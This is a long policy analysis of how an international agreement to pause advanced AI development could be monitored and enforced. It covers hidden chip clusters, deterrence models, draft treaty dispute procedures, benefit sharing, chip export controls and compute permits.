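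A state could also build on a model that already exists. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, takes far less compute than training a new one. Daley adds that some models gain new abilities when they use more computing time on each question, with no new training. The methods that Baker and colleagues describe cover thousands of chips running for months, so they would miss much of this. Scher and Thiergart propose keeping a model's weights inside one secure data centre and watching it closely. That only helps with models that nobody has released or stolen.

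### What are the odds of finding a hidden project?

Published estimates mostly cover how many chips governments could trace, not how likely they would be to discover a project. The research group Epoch AI has found the buildings that hold about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It has traced 15.7 million, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the others, leaving roughly a million, about 5 percent of the total, unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest possible hidden cluster.

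The AI Futures Project's estimates are lower. Astral Codex Ten reports that inspectors would miss 1.5 percent of existing chips under Plan A, and Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 percent of AI compute sits in large data centres that countries could declare. The project also estimates, with 80 percent confidence, that a well-run Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could obtain 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear evidence of a violation. However, it says its members had different intuitions about covert projects.

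These numbers are compatible with the 5 percent figure because Epoch AI worked from public sources, while Plan A assumes that two governments would open sales records and order companies to cooperate. No one has tested either figure in practice, and the lower one depends on each government honestly searching its own country. Koopmanschap and Barten did not examine how the United States and China would check each other's searches.

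If inspectors tracked all new chips, they would need to search for hidden ones only at the start of the agreement. A state that had hidden some chips would then depend on its staff to keep the secret.

In Gan's model, a 32 percent chance of discovery within 12 months is enough to deter cheating at the start of a pause. If 100 people knew about a secret project and each decided independently whether to report it, each would need only about a 0.4 percent chance of doing so that year. Loyalty, fear and limited knowledge can push the chance per person far below that. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and went 14 years before a senior insider defected. AI researchers change jobs and countries more easily than Soviet weapons scientists could, and a reward might persuade some of them to report a secret AI project, but nobody has tried a reward programme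 for this.

### How much time would be left to respond?

Gan assumes that a rival can restart its own programme as soon as it discovers a breach. In practice, officials would first have to confirm the evidence and persuade their leaders to act. Every month this took would leave inspectors one month less to find the secret project.

His formulas still work if we subtract the delay from the response window. At the start of the pause, the response window is 12 months and the critical window is 6.9 months, so the two countries could spend about five months confirming a finding and deciding what to do. A year into the pause they would have less than two months, and after 18 months they would have almost none.

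A contested complaint under the ozone treaty can take six months just to reach the Implementation Committee. If an AI pause had the same delay, monitoring at the start of the pause would have to find a secret project in about 16 months on average instead of 31. At Gan's baseline cost, neither country would pay for monitoring that fast.

Daley also worries that monitors might detect a forbidden training run only after somebody has finished and copied the model. Detection that late, he writes, provides "information, not a warning". He wants chips to prove what they are doing during a run, and inspectors to be able to demand quick access. Training runs that last months leave time for this in declared data centres, but nobody is monitoring the runs in hidden ones.

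A hidden project usually has to choose between speed and secrecy. One large enough to win within a year would need many chips and people, which would make it easier to find. A smaller one might take a decade or more, by Plan A's estimate, leaving even slow investigators plenty of time.

This reassurance is weakest for the breaches that are hardest to detect. A state that found a much better training method, or obtained an advanced model's weights, could advance quickly with few chips. An estimate based only on hidden chips would then overstate the time available to respond.

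### Would checks or built-in rules make an agreement more stable?

If a rival discovers cheating quickly, the cheater gets only a small head start. Aarne and Petrie build a simple model around this point. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state, and losing a race is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. A state keeps the agreement if

W × (1 − p) × h < 1

W is the value of winning the race safely, p is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and h is the chance that the first state to cheat wins. If hardware on the chips reported a violation almost immediately, both states would start racing at nearly the same time, so h would be close to one half.

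Aarne and Petrie give an example in which W is 1.5 and p is 10 percent. The agreement is then stable as long as h is below 74 percent, so a government would need odds of about three to one in its favor before cheating made sense. They think fast checks could probably keep the odds well below that.

The conclusion depends heavily on W. If W is 2, the limit on h falls to 56 percent. If it is above about 2.2, a state would rather race at even odds than comply, so even instant detection would not deter it. Aarne and Petrie say that if governments valued territory and resources in proportion to their size, W would be between 2 and 10, depending on the share a state expected to hold under the agreement. Their lower figure assumes that governments care much more about keeping what they have than about gaining more. Many governments may fit that assumption, but an agreement also has to work for those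 that want more.

Fast checks also leave both sides with large amounts of compute that they can redirect as soon as the agreement fails, so one discovered breach could set off a sudden and dangerous race. Chips that block forbidden work would avoid this as long as the blocks held, but Aarne and Petrie generally expect checks to be more stable, because a state that defeated the blocks would get a head start.

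Built-in rules would work better against a breach that did irreversible harm within hours. They would also work better if a cheater had to physically alter chips one by one, since its illegal compute would then grow slowly. A single software flaw that affected every chip would let illegal compute grow quickly, and states might refuse to sign because they could not rule out such a flaw.

*Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article, suggests that states build AI agents that obey instructions unless they would breach a particular treaty. If such agents did much of a government's work, many of them would refuse to help a leader cheat. The idea depends on agents that interpret treaties reliably, clear rules about who is responsible for their actions, and a way for other states to confirm that a government uses them. Scher and Thiergart think a similar design is probably feasible for current systems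 after a few years of research, but could be extremely difficult for much more capable ones.

### Could states agree on warnings instead of limits?

Daley's proposal, published in War on the Rocks, would require less of both sides. The United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size before it began, but neither would have to stop developing AI. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would keep records that nobody could secretly alter. A jointly run technical office would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. The two countries would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow.

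Even records of chip use could expose secrets, since they might show how fast a country could expand its computing or which sites did military work. A government that feared this would share less. Its rival would then have more doubts and ask for more access, which would make the first government more nervous. Better AI could make the problem worse by extracting more secrets from the same records. Daley suggests that inspectors test in advance how much each kind of record gives away, and that the inspected country be able to see what the inspectors keep.

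The parties would also have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political choices, because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

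Daley himself expects states to join only if being surprised would hurt them more than secrecy would help them, and this is the proposal's main limit. A country in the lead that expected a lasting advantage would have no reason to warn its rival. The arrangement could therefore reduce suspicion between countries that doubt a breakout is possible, but it would do little about a government that thinks one is possible.

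## Which breaches of an AI agreement could be handled without punishment?

Most breaches of an AI agreement would probably be small. A company might file its list of chips late, or a university might run a computing job that inspectors could not identify. Governments could respond much as the parties to the ozone treaty did, with questions, advice and a deadline. That response would be dangerous if the breach were part of a secret breakout, because it would give the cheater more time.

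Whether a breach could be handled without punishment depends partly on whether the other side can still correct it and whether delay helps the party that committed it. The ozone parties spent years dealing with Russia's late phase-out, and Russia gained little from the delay beyond some income from CFCs. But a state with a hidden AI project would gain the time it needed to finish.

### Sorting breaches by what they could lead to

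The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft agreement in November 2025 whose limits help to show how serious a breach is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The limit on unmonitored clusters is still 16 leading chips, as in the institute's earlier draft treaty.

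| Breach | Is there time to correct it? | Does delay help the party in breach? | First answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late or faulty declaration | Usually, if few chips are missing | Only if the missing chips are running | Help with the inventory, and a deadline |
| Unclear activity | Yes, if the owner stops the work | Yes, if the work goes on | Questions, with the chips switched off |
| Limited overshoot of a compute cap | Usually, if the model stays locked up | Yes, if the party keeps using the model | Stop the run, secure the model, ask why |
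| Hidden training programme | Perhaps only months | Yes | Countermeasures, with talks alongside |

**Late or faulty declarations** would be common at first. The earlier version of the draft, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, gives states 120 days to find and register their chips, and then requires an updated list every 90 days. Some governments would lack the staff to do this, as many did when they had to report their CFC use. Sixteen overlooked chips running at 40 percent of full speed would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, while a thousand would take about a month. The number of missing chips therefore matters more than how late the declaration is. Inspectors would have to add up small omissions, because several small clusters can share one training run.

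**Unclear activity** might be a data centre using more electricity than its declared jobs explain. Under the website draft, if inspectors cannot tell whether chips are doing forbidden work, the owner must switch them off and let inspectors check that they stay off. This removes the advantage of delay without accusing anyone, but an innocent owner still loses the use of the chips.

Accidental discoveries are harder to handle. A researcher doing permitted work might find a much better training method. Scher and colleagues propose that each state set up a secure channel for reporting and containing such findings. Although a discovery can't be undone, it makes sense to treat the researcher leniently, because punishment would discourage others from reporting what they find.

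How serious **a limited overshoot** is depends on where the cap is. According to Scher and colleagues, training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Anyone can download both models, so a run that used twice the proposed limit would probably not produce anything decisive, although better training methods get more out of the same compute every year. A similar overshoot could be far more serious under Plan A, which would let AI reach the level of top human experts. The website draft would require a state that discovers such a run to report it, stop it and wait for approval before continuing.

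A hidden training programme is the one case where help makes little sense, because a government that conceals a project knows the rules and has the capacity to follow them. A small project might need a decade to succeed, which leaves time for talks, but outsiders would seldom know how small it was.

Cold War officials had a similar problem. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, describes how they learned to distinguish Soviet cheating that mattered militarily from cheating that only cast doubt on Soviet honesty. He adds that this became harder in treaties with many members, because the same breach can threaten one country but not another.

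### Why start with cooperation?

Responding to breaches with cooperation encourages states to report their own. If a company secretly trained a forbidden model, its own government might well find out first, and officials would have less reason to hide the breach if they expected help rather than sanctions. Neither version of the institute's draft includes this incentive, since both give the governing council the same list of measures to use against a state that reported itself and a state that inspectors caught.

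Handling minor breaches without punishment also keeps states inside the agreement, where inspectors can monitor them. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to build nuclear weapons, and Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop it. Punishing a state for a faulty chip register would not be worth driving it out of the agreement.

The third advantage is that talking filters out false alarms. Gan's game leaves them out, so the following calculation is not his. Suppose inspectors wrongly find one honest country in ten in breach, and a race follows each time. Complying is then worth 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 2.35 instead of 2.5. A cheater still gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if it gets caught. The chance of detection needed to deter it is therefore

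(3.2 − 2.35) / (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 39%

compared with 32 percent when every finding is true. The agreement is also worth less, so the countries will pay less for monitoring. Together, the two effects raise the critical window from 6.9 months to about 9.8. The pause would then last until about month 8 instead of month 18.9.

The calculation assumes that closer inspection doesn't change the error rate, but more monitoring would probably produce more mistakes. If the agreement deters cheating, nearly every alarm will be false, and governments will be tempted to ignore them all. Cheating would then become worthwhile again. Talks and quick access to the suspect site let a government take an alarm seriously without restarting the race.

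### What does the delay cost?

Every month spent on talks leaves one month less to respond to a breach. Gan calculates how long a 36-month pause can last if a country needs time to respond after discovering a breach.

| Delay before the response | Last supportable month | Last supportable month if monitoring costs half as much |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 31.8 |
| One month | 14.8 | 30.6 |
| Two months | 10.9 | 25.4 |

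Two months of delay shorten the agreement by eight months at the baseline cost of monitoring. With cheaper monitoring, the agreement starts with a larger margin, so the first month of talks barely shortens it.

A cooperative stage and false alarms both use up the response window, so we can compare their effects. In the example above, mistakes raised the critical window by about 2.9 months, so a cooperative stage that caught every mistake would be worth having if it took less time than that. If it caught only half of them, it would have to finish in about a month and a half. These limits would change with the error rate, but they suggest that weeks of consultation can be worthwhile and that the six months a contested ozone complaint can take would not be.

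In Gan's game, a country that gets caught can't stop its project and return to the agreement, so the game leaves out the main benefit the ozone parties got from patience. If a government could be certain of bringing a cheater back, it would have more reason to talk than the table implies.

### What do the draft treaties provide?

The institute's November draft takes a dispute through several steps:

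1. A state that suspects another notifies it and the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The other state must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days.
2. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the first state can ask the council to look into it or to order an inspection. The suspected state must open the site within 24 hours of the council's call.
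3. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".
4. Protective Actions include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in emergencies, states are supposed to try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first.

The early deadlines are short. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft is partly based, allows ten days for clarification, and the ozone procedure allows three months. Scher and colleagues hope that states will wait for a ruling if it comes quickly enough. In Gan's model, consultation that actually ended within a week would shorten the agreement by only about a month. But the dispute article sets no deadline for the council's ruling, so a dispute that reaches the council could take much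 longer.

The council is also poorly placed to judge its own members. It must agree by consensus to an inspection, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Under the ozone procedure, a state under review takes no part in adopting the recommendations about it. The website draft came closer to this rule, because its 15-member council could order an inspection by majority vote. The later draft favours the two powers because no AI agreement can work without them. It partly makes up for the veto by giving both countries all the monitoring data, so that each can reach its own conclusions.

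Neither version lists money or technical advice as a response to a violation. The website draft mentions helping members build capacity only as something states may fund voluntarily. This gap is strange because many early breaches would come from governments that had never counted their chips.

As precedents for the last resort, Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. An attack on a Chinese or American data centre could start a nuclear war, so the threat is least believable against the two countries most able to break out. Each state would also decide for itself whether the evidence justified an attack, and the council would review the decision only afterwards. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger of misuse and add safeguards,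 such as a public statement of what would end the attack. They argue that an explicit threat deters better than an unspoken one.

They also admit that their draft may leave little time to respond. It lets states keep their chips for permitted uses, so a state that openly abandoned the agreement could move quickly. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a breakout might take a decade or more, but people would lose much of the AI they already use.

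The institute's draft adds many of the steps that Plan A lacks, but they all depend on a government choosing to act.

### Why might the injured state do nothing?

The American strategist Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought that arms controllers worried too much about detection. Iklé (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of discovery would not deter a state unless it expected the consequences to outweigh its gains. He returned to the problem in January 1961 in a *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?", which Roberts summarises.

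Iklé saw several reasons why a victim might fail to respond. It may not want to risk long-term policies that seem more important than answering one breach. World opinion does not help much, because people forget quickly. The violator can also exploit the weaknesses of international organisations to escape punishment.

He distinguished between measures that restore the situation before the treaty and measures that go further. Restoring the old situation is a weak deterrent, in his view, because the cheater wins if nobody responds and ends up no worse off if somebody does. To deter cheating, he argued, the victims must show that they will spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race.

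In Gan's game, restarting the race is a restorative measure, and it can deter cheating because a race is worse for the cheater than the agreement it gave up. If a state valued the two equally (C = R), deterring it would require a 100 percent chance of detection. Iklé's pessimism therefore applies best to states that get little from an agreement. It also applies to a victim that hesitates to restart the race because it fears racing or because its leaders would have to admit that their agreement had failed.

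*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2021) examines four undisputed violations that unfolded over years: Germany's breaches of the Treaty of Versailles, the Krasnoyarsk radar, and the Iraqi and North Korean cases. It uses long cases in order to follow how each side reacted, so it leaves out disputes that were settled quickly. Still, an AI agreement might not survive a dispute that lasted years.

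Roberts found that by 2001 governments had many more ways to respond to breaches than Iklé had expected, including permanent inspection bodies and better-targeted sanctions. But countries seldom helped when a breach did not threaten them. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian governments showed little interest in Iraq's. An AI breakout might threaten everyone, which could make a coalition easier to build if other governments believed the evidence.

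Other governments might not accept a country's evidence of a breach. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and failed to convince many friendly governments. The Clinton administration had similar trouble after it bombed a factory in Sudan that it linked to weapons. Roberts suspects that some governments also found it more convenient to dispute American evidence than to act on it.

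### Would heavier penalties help?

A penalty beyond the return to racing lowers a caught cheater's payoff, so less monitoring is enough to deter cheating. But an honest state may suffer the same penalty by mistake, and it will consider that risk before joining. The table adds a penalty to Gan's game at the start of the pause. This assumes that other countries can impose the penalty, and the calculation is again not Gan's. A state that refuses the agreement and races gets a payoff of 1.0.

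| Extra penalty for a state found in breach | Value of joining if every finding is true | Value of joining if inspectors wrongly accuse one honest state in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.64 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 2.09 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 2.27 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 0.98 |

If inspectors never make mistakes, heavier penalties always make the agreement more attractive, because honest states save on monitoring and are never penalized. With one false accusation in ten, a moderate penalty still helps, but a penalty of 10 makes joining worse than racing. Reducing mistakes therefore helps the agreement more than raising the penalty does, and it makes heavier penalties acceptable later.

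Under the institute's draft, a state that joins and later withdraws must give 12 months' notice, surrender its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or have them made useless, and accept that it could still face an attack. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice. The draft's terms make sense for keeping superintelligence from former members, but a government that mistrusts the council may decide never to join. That would be a serious loss, since Scher says the plan relies heavily on many countries taking part.

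### Help for some breaches, prompt countermeasures for others

An agreement could set up two tracks for breaches and send correctable faults to a help track. The state would get technical advice, money if it lacked the means, and a deadline for fixing the fault, and it would have to stop any suspect work in the meantime. A state that reported its own fault would get credit for doing so. Repeated or combined faults would count together, so that a state could not hide a large breach by splitting it into many small ones.

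Possible breakouts would go to a fast track with countermeasures agreed in advance. The injured state could begin them without the council's permission, which would reduce the hesitation that worried Iklé. The countermeasures should start with reversible steps, such as preparing data centres to restart and suspending chip deliveries. Full-scale training and sanctions would follow if the suspected state refused inspectors or the evidence proved sound.

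Talks could continue throughout. If confirming a finding takes a month and restarting development takes another, doing one after the other takes two months, and Gan's pause can last until month 10.9. Doing both at once cuts the delay to a month and extends the pause to month 14.8. But innocent states would sometimes see their rivals preparing to race.

The weak point is deciding quickly which track a case belongs to. A cheater would try to make its breach look like a clerical error. If a third of real breakouts stayed in the help track until it was too late, inspectors would need a 48 percent chance of detecting each breakout instead of 32 percent. Sending every doubtful case to the fast track would bring back the problem of false alarms.

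Governments could decide faster whether to punish a breach if they agreed on triggers in advance, such as a number of missing chips, a refusal to admit inspectors within 24 hours, or work that continued after an order to stop. All of these are easier to establish than intent. Someone would still have to judge, within days, the cases that the triggers didn't cover, partly on intelligence that governments would not want to share. If the United States and China had to agree on each case, either could stall, but if each decided alone, a government that wanted to leave the agreement could treat a late form as a breakout.

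Triggers based on chip numbers would also miss the most dangerous small projects. A few hundred undeclared chips would normally belong in the help track, but they could be the start of a breakout if the people running them had stolen the weights of an advanced model. An inspector who only counted chips could not tell the two cases apart.

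## Could keeping an AI agreement be made as cheap as keeping the ozone treaty?

States had little reason to break the ozone treaty because they could buy cheap substitutes, poorer members got money from a fund, and members restricted trade with outsiders. Under an AI agreement, permitted AI systems could serve as substitutes, leading countries could share access or revenue with states that limit their AI development, and members could deny advanced chips to outsiders. Most states might then lose little by complying, but these measures might not satisfy a government that wants to dominate its rivals.

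### Permitted AI as a substitute

Most people who pay for AI want help with tasks such as writing code or answering customers, and a system below an agreed limit can do much of that work. Even if an agreement froze AI at its present level, companies would probably keep finding uses for it for years, because they are slow to build new tools into their work.

Plan A would allow far more growth than a freeze would. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. Robots and compute could grow fourfold every year under the plan, according to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong. In the scenario, American output grows by more than 80 percent a year from 2033. The reviewer, who largely endorses the plan, expects about 30 to 60 percent, under looser restrictions. Even 30 percent would be far more than any large economy has sustained.

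A generous limit also makes cheating less rewarding. A hidden project has to overtake the permitted systems, which is hard when developers keep improving those systems with nearly all the world's chips. Under an almost complete halt, a hidden cluster of the same size would have much less competition, so the reviewer considers covert projects more dangerous.

But a generous limit leaves both sides with more compute to misuse if the agreement collapses. Tom Davidson, whose concerns the review discusses, warns that this stockpile could make slow, fairly safe AI development fast and dangerous. The reviewer is less worried because researchers would have used the extra years to learn how to make AI safe.

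### Being ahead has no substitute

A refrigerator with a new coolant keeps food as cold as one with CFCs, and its owner does not care which gas the neighbours use. But a government may want AI mainly for a lead over its rivals, and a permitted system that every country can use would not give it that lead, however useful the system is.

Supporters of a pause reply that restraint on both sides preserves relative positions. In Gan's model, the leader is as far ahead after two years of compliance as it was on the first day. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an arms control deal that lets both countries take their time without fearing that the other will race ahead. That is a good reason to prefer a pause to an open race, but it does not remove the temptation to cheat, because a government that secretly breaks the agreement wants to change the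 relative positions.

The country that is behind may also dislike having its position frozen. In Gan's baseline, each country gets half of the control over the future, which avoids this problem. The pause lasts only until month 2.9 if the leader gets 60 percent, but until month 25.7 if the leader gets 45 percent, because the follower is harder to deter from cheating and then gains more by complying.

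Another reply is that much of the demand for AI comes from its usefulness. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a race needs a finishing line, and that countries' pursuit of GDP has none. If AI mainly makes countries richer, one country can gain without stopping another from gaining. They argue that cooperation could deliver most of the benefits that racing promises, such as faster growth and cures for diseases.

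This reply should persuade a government that doubts AI can bring dominance. It is much less convincing to a government that expects a decisive strategic advantage, because that is the one benefit cooperation cannot give both sides.

Plan A tries to make small leads worthless by requiring companies to publish their research. The review quotes the plan's reasoning that AI companies' main advantage over competitors is better algorithms, which they would have little reason to race for if everyone shared them. This could work well for companies that obey the rules, but a hidden project could still read their published research.

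### Paying states that hold back

The closest counterpart to the ozone fund is benefit sharing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes three things that leading AI countries could share: resources such as chips and training, access to AI systems, and money. They could make any of these conditional on joining an agreement, much as the American "Atoms for Peace" programme promoted peaceful nuclear technology while trying to limit its dangers. A state that expected a share of the benefits might put less money into a risky programme of its own, because it would be less badly off if it lost the race.

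The sums so far are small compared with the ozone fund's. The United States has pledged $100 million to widen access to AI in developing countries, and its export bank financed almost $8 million of AI purchases between January 2020 and September 2023. The ozone fund had paid out $3.63 billion by 2021, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Polluting the Protocol* (2024). Dennis and her co-authors also present the American programmes as ways to win partners and markets rather than as rewards for restraint.

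Treaty proposals say little about amounts:

- *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would oblige its members to work "in good-faith" towards distributing the benefits of safe AI around the world.
- *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a joint research project whose members would share the gains equitably.
- *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would buy or develop AI systems and distribute them to countries that companies serve poorly.
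- MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would offer members time on the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work. Richer members would give poorer ones technical help and pay part of their costs.

The ozone fund could set specific payments because it covered the extra cost of converting factories, which accountants can estimate. Nobody can similarly estimate what a country would lose by giving up a chance of dominance. But most countries have no such chance, and modest help could matter to them. In January 2025, ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month, so a year's subscription came to at least a fifth of the average annual income in low-income countries.

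Even for these countries, access may be a weak reward. The best-known AI systems were already available in most of the world, and if AI spreads through the market, a state can get it without joining an agreement. Dennis and her co-authors also warn that leading states could later withdraw the benefits, which would leave countries that relied on them worse off.

Sharing technology is harder between the United States and China. It narrows the gap between rivals, which some models suggest can draw a lagging state into a race it would otherwise have avoided. Paying money avoids this problem, but the timing of the payment matters. Suppose the leader in Gan's game transfers 0.2 of its payoff to the follower. The results below are not Gan's.

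If the leader pays in instalments, a follower that cheats in secret keeps collecting the money until someone notices. The pause then lasts until about month 18 instead of month 18.9, because the payments leave the leader with less to spend on monitoring. If the leader instead pays a single sum at the end, on condition that the follower has complied throughout, the pause lasts until about month 26. The World Bank similarly paid CFC producers in Russia only after inspectors confirmed that their plants were shut. The leader would probably have to deposit the money with a third party, since the follower might not trust the leader to pay.

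This improvement depends on Gan's assumption that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that response time also shrinks as compute grows, the payment makes the agreement end sooner, because the leader gets less from complying and is more tempted to cheat.

A payment also fails when the prize is very large. If control is worth 20 instead of 4, removing the follower's temptation completely would take a payment of 6.3, but the leader gains only 3.9 from cooperating, so it would rather race than pay.

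### Denying chips to outsiders

The parties to the ozone treaty restricted trade with countries outside it, partly to stop factories from moving to places without rules. An AI agreement would face the same problem. MIRI expects firms in countries outside an agreement to undercut firms that pay for safety and monitoring, and the firms that lose business to lobby their own governments against joining. Researchers could also move, and even a few might make a difference to a small programme.

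Under MIRI's proposed agreement, members would deny AI chips and the equipment for making them to countries outside it, and ban imports of AI services developed there. Members would also have to stop their citizens from funding, teaching or working on banned research anywhere in the world. Outside countries could keep the chips they already had, but these would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

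Other proposals are milder. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a plan for an international organisation that would certify countries that met safety standards. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes preventing companies that refuse oversight from collecting enough advanced chips for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The rule would affect only a few companies, once or twice a year each.

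Denying chips to countries outside the agreement should work better than the ozone treaty's trade bans did. India and South Korea could make their own CFCs, but very few firms can make advanced AI chips, their memory or the machines that print the chips. MIRI argues that if the United States, China and their close allies all joined, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to produce the most advanced AI hardware. Most countries with many chips also depend on trade with the United States, China or both.

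Denial would be less effective if one of the two powers stayed out. The best available test of such pressure is the United States' restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China, in place since 2022, and the results are mixed. MIRI reports that China is trying to copy each step of chip production but is progressing slowly because the hardware is complex, so the delay does not show how much the restrictions achieved. A Chinese company still trained DeepSeek-R1, and in November 2026 the United States had to extend its restrictions to chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. The controls also depend on cooperation from Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

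Gan's simulation gives a rough idea of how much hardware restrictions could slow a follower. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens the time it needs to overtake a leader that has halted from 12 months to 13.3, and cutting the speed of its own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. These delays are small because most of the follower's early progress comes from the leader's ideas. Halving the rate at which those ideas spread lengthens the time to 14.9 months, which suggests that Plan A's open research could shorten the response window. The simulation does not measure the effect of the actual controls.

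The United States cannot threaten to withhold chips it already denies China, but it could offer to supply them. That would make compliance more valuable to China, but it would also give China more compute for a secret advance, and a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up much sooner. MIRI's idea of access to supervised clusters might reduce this danger, since China could use the chips without being able to redirect them secretly.

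### Tradable compute permits

Permits could make a limit on compute cheaper to meet. A government sets a total and sells permits that companies can trade, so the chips go to whoever can earn the most from them. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), companies under Plan A would bid for permits to build robots or compute in special economic zones, and the government would pay the revenue to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend". The paper compares this to a tax on capital combined with a universal basic income. A narrow group would still own the machines, but the permit payments would be hard to evade because companies would make them before building.

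In the scenario, the American limit for 2032 is 80 million robots and compute equal to 5 billion H100 chips. A robot permit would cost about $200,000, and the dividend would be $45,000. If the robot limit had risen fourfold that year, companies could add 60 million robots and would pay about $12 trillion for permits, or roughly $35,000 per American. The dividend therefore depends on the enormous growth the plan expects.

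Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes requiring permits only for high-stakes training runs. A developer with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits for the same amount of compute. Regulators would enforce the limit through random audits and escalating penalties, and auction revenue could pay for inspectors in poorer countries. Christoph bases the proposal on the European carbon market, where emissions have fallen by about 47 percent since 2005, although regulators gave out too many permits at first and the price crashed. He acknowledges that developers might split a large training run into pieces to stay below the threshold.

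*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) would limit the computing that companies use to serve consumers but leave training unrestricted, on the grounds that limiting training would harm research. That might save energy, but it would do nothing to slow a race, and it would restrict the uses that make compliance attractive.

Trading compute permits makes more sense within each country, under national limits fixed by the treaty, than between rival states. It does not matter who buys a carbon permit, because a ton of carbon does the same damage whoever emits it. But it matters a great deal which state holds the compute, and if American companies could buy China's permits, trading would change the balance that the agreement was supposed to preserve.

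Governments would still have to agree on those limits, and the reviewer of Plan A sees no obvious way to divide the robots. The reviewer expects the United States to object to limits based on existing numbers, and thinks a limit per person would reduce China's lead.

Expensive permits would also make smuggling profitable, as the scarcity of CFCs did in the 1990s. Consumer chips are one possible loophole. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A would consider requiring permits for these chips, or redesigning them so that they could not train AI, if their production approached twice its current level.

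### Equal safety research

Gan also examines requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research during the pause, a measure with no close equivalent in the ozone treaty. In his baseline, the follower learns how to make AI safe only half as fast as the leader. Inspectors could check that both countries did the required research.

In Gan's simulation, this lowers the chance of a catastrophe linked to a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. He applies the same proportional cut to the risk in his game, lowering it from 10 to 6.8 percent. Complying is then worth 2.6 instead of 2.5, while the payoff from a breakout stays at 3.2. Cheating is therefore less tempting, and both countries can accept more monitoring. The critical window falls from 6.9 months to 5.4, and the pause can last until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9.

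The pause would last longer than before unless the extra inspections raised the cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent.

The size of the gain is uncertain, because the simulated risk falls by only 0.7 percentage points while the risk in the game falls by 3.2. Gan finds that each point cut from the risk adds about two months to the pause, so a cut of 0.7 points would extend it by about a month and a half.

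He also assumes that only compliance becomes safer, but a government that broke the agreement would still know what it had learned about safety. If that knowledge reduced the danger of a breakout and of a race by the same proportion, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would rise from 32 to 43 percent. Safety research would then make cheating more attractive as well as making the agreement more valuable.

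### Which supports reduce the temptation?

A benefit reduces the temptation to cheat only if states get it for complying and not for cheating. The next table adds such a benefit to Gan's game and shows how likely detection must then be to deter a breakout. The benefit is worth 0.5, a third of what each country gains from cooperating at the baseline. These calculations are not Gan's either.

| Benefit worth 0.5 | Control worth 4 | Control worth 20 |
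|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 62% |
| A state keeps it even if caught | 32% | 62% |
| A state loses it when caught | 26% | 59% |
| A state gets it only by complying to the end | 9% | 57% |

A country's own permitted AI systems mostly belong in the second row. They reduce what the country gives up by complying, but a cheater can use them too. Domestic permits also make compliance easier without reducing the temptation to cheat. A generous limit does reduce that temptation somewhat, because a hidden project then has to beat stronger rivals.

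Supervised chips and shared access belong in the third row if other members can cut them off. Denying chips to outsiders mainly affects whether a state joins, and a member that cheats in secret keeps its supply until someone discovers the breach.

A payment at the end belongs in the last row, as does equal safety research if Gan is right that it makes only compliance safer. These supports directly reduce the temptation to cheat, and they help a lot when control is worth 4. When control is worth 20, a benefit of the same size makes little difference. It would have to be about six times as large to bring the required chance of detection back down to 32 percent.
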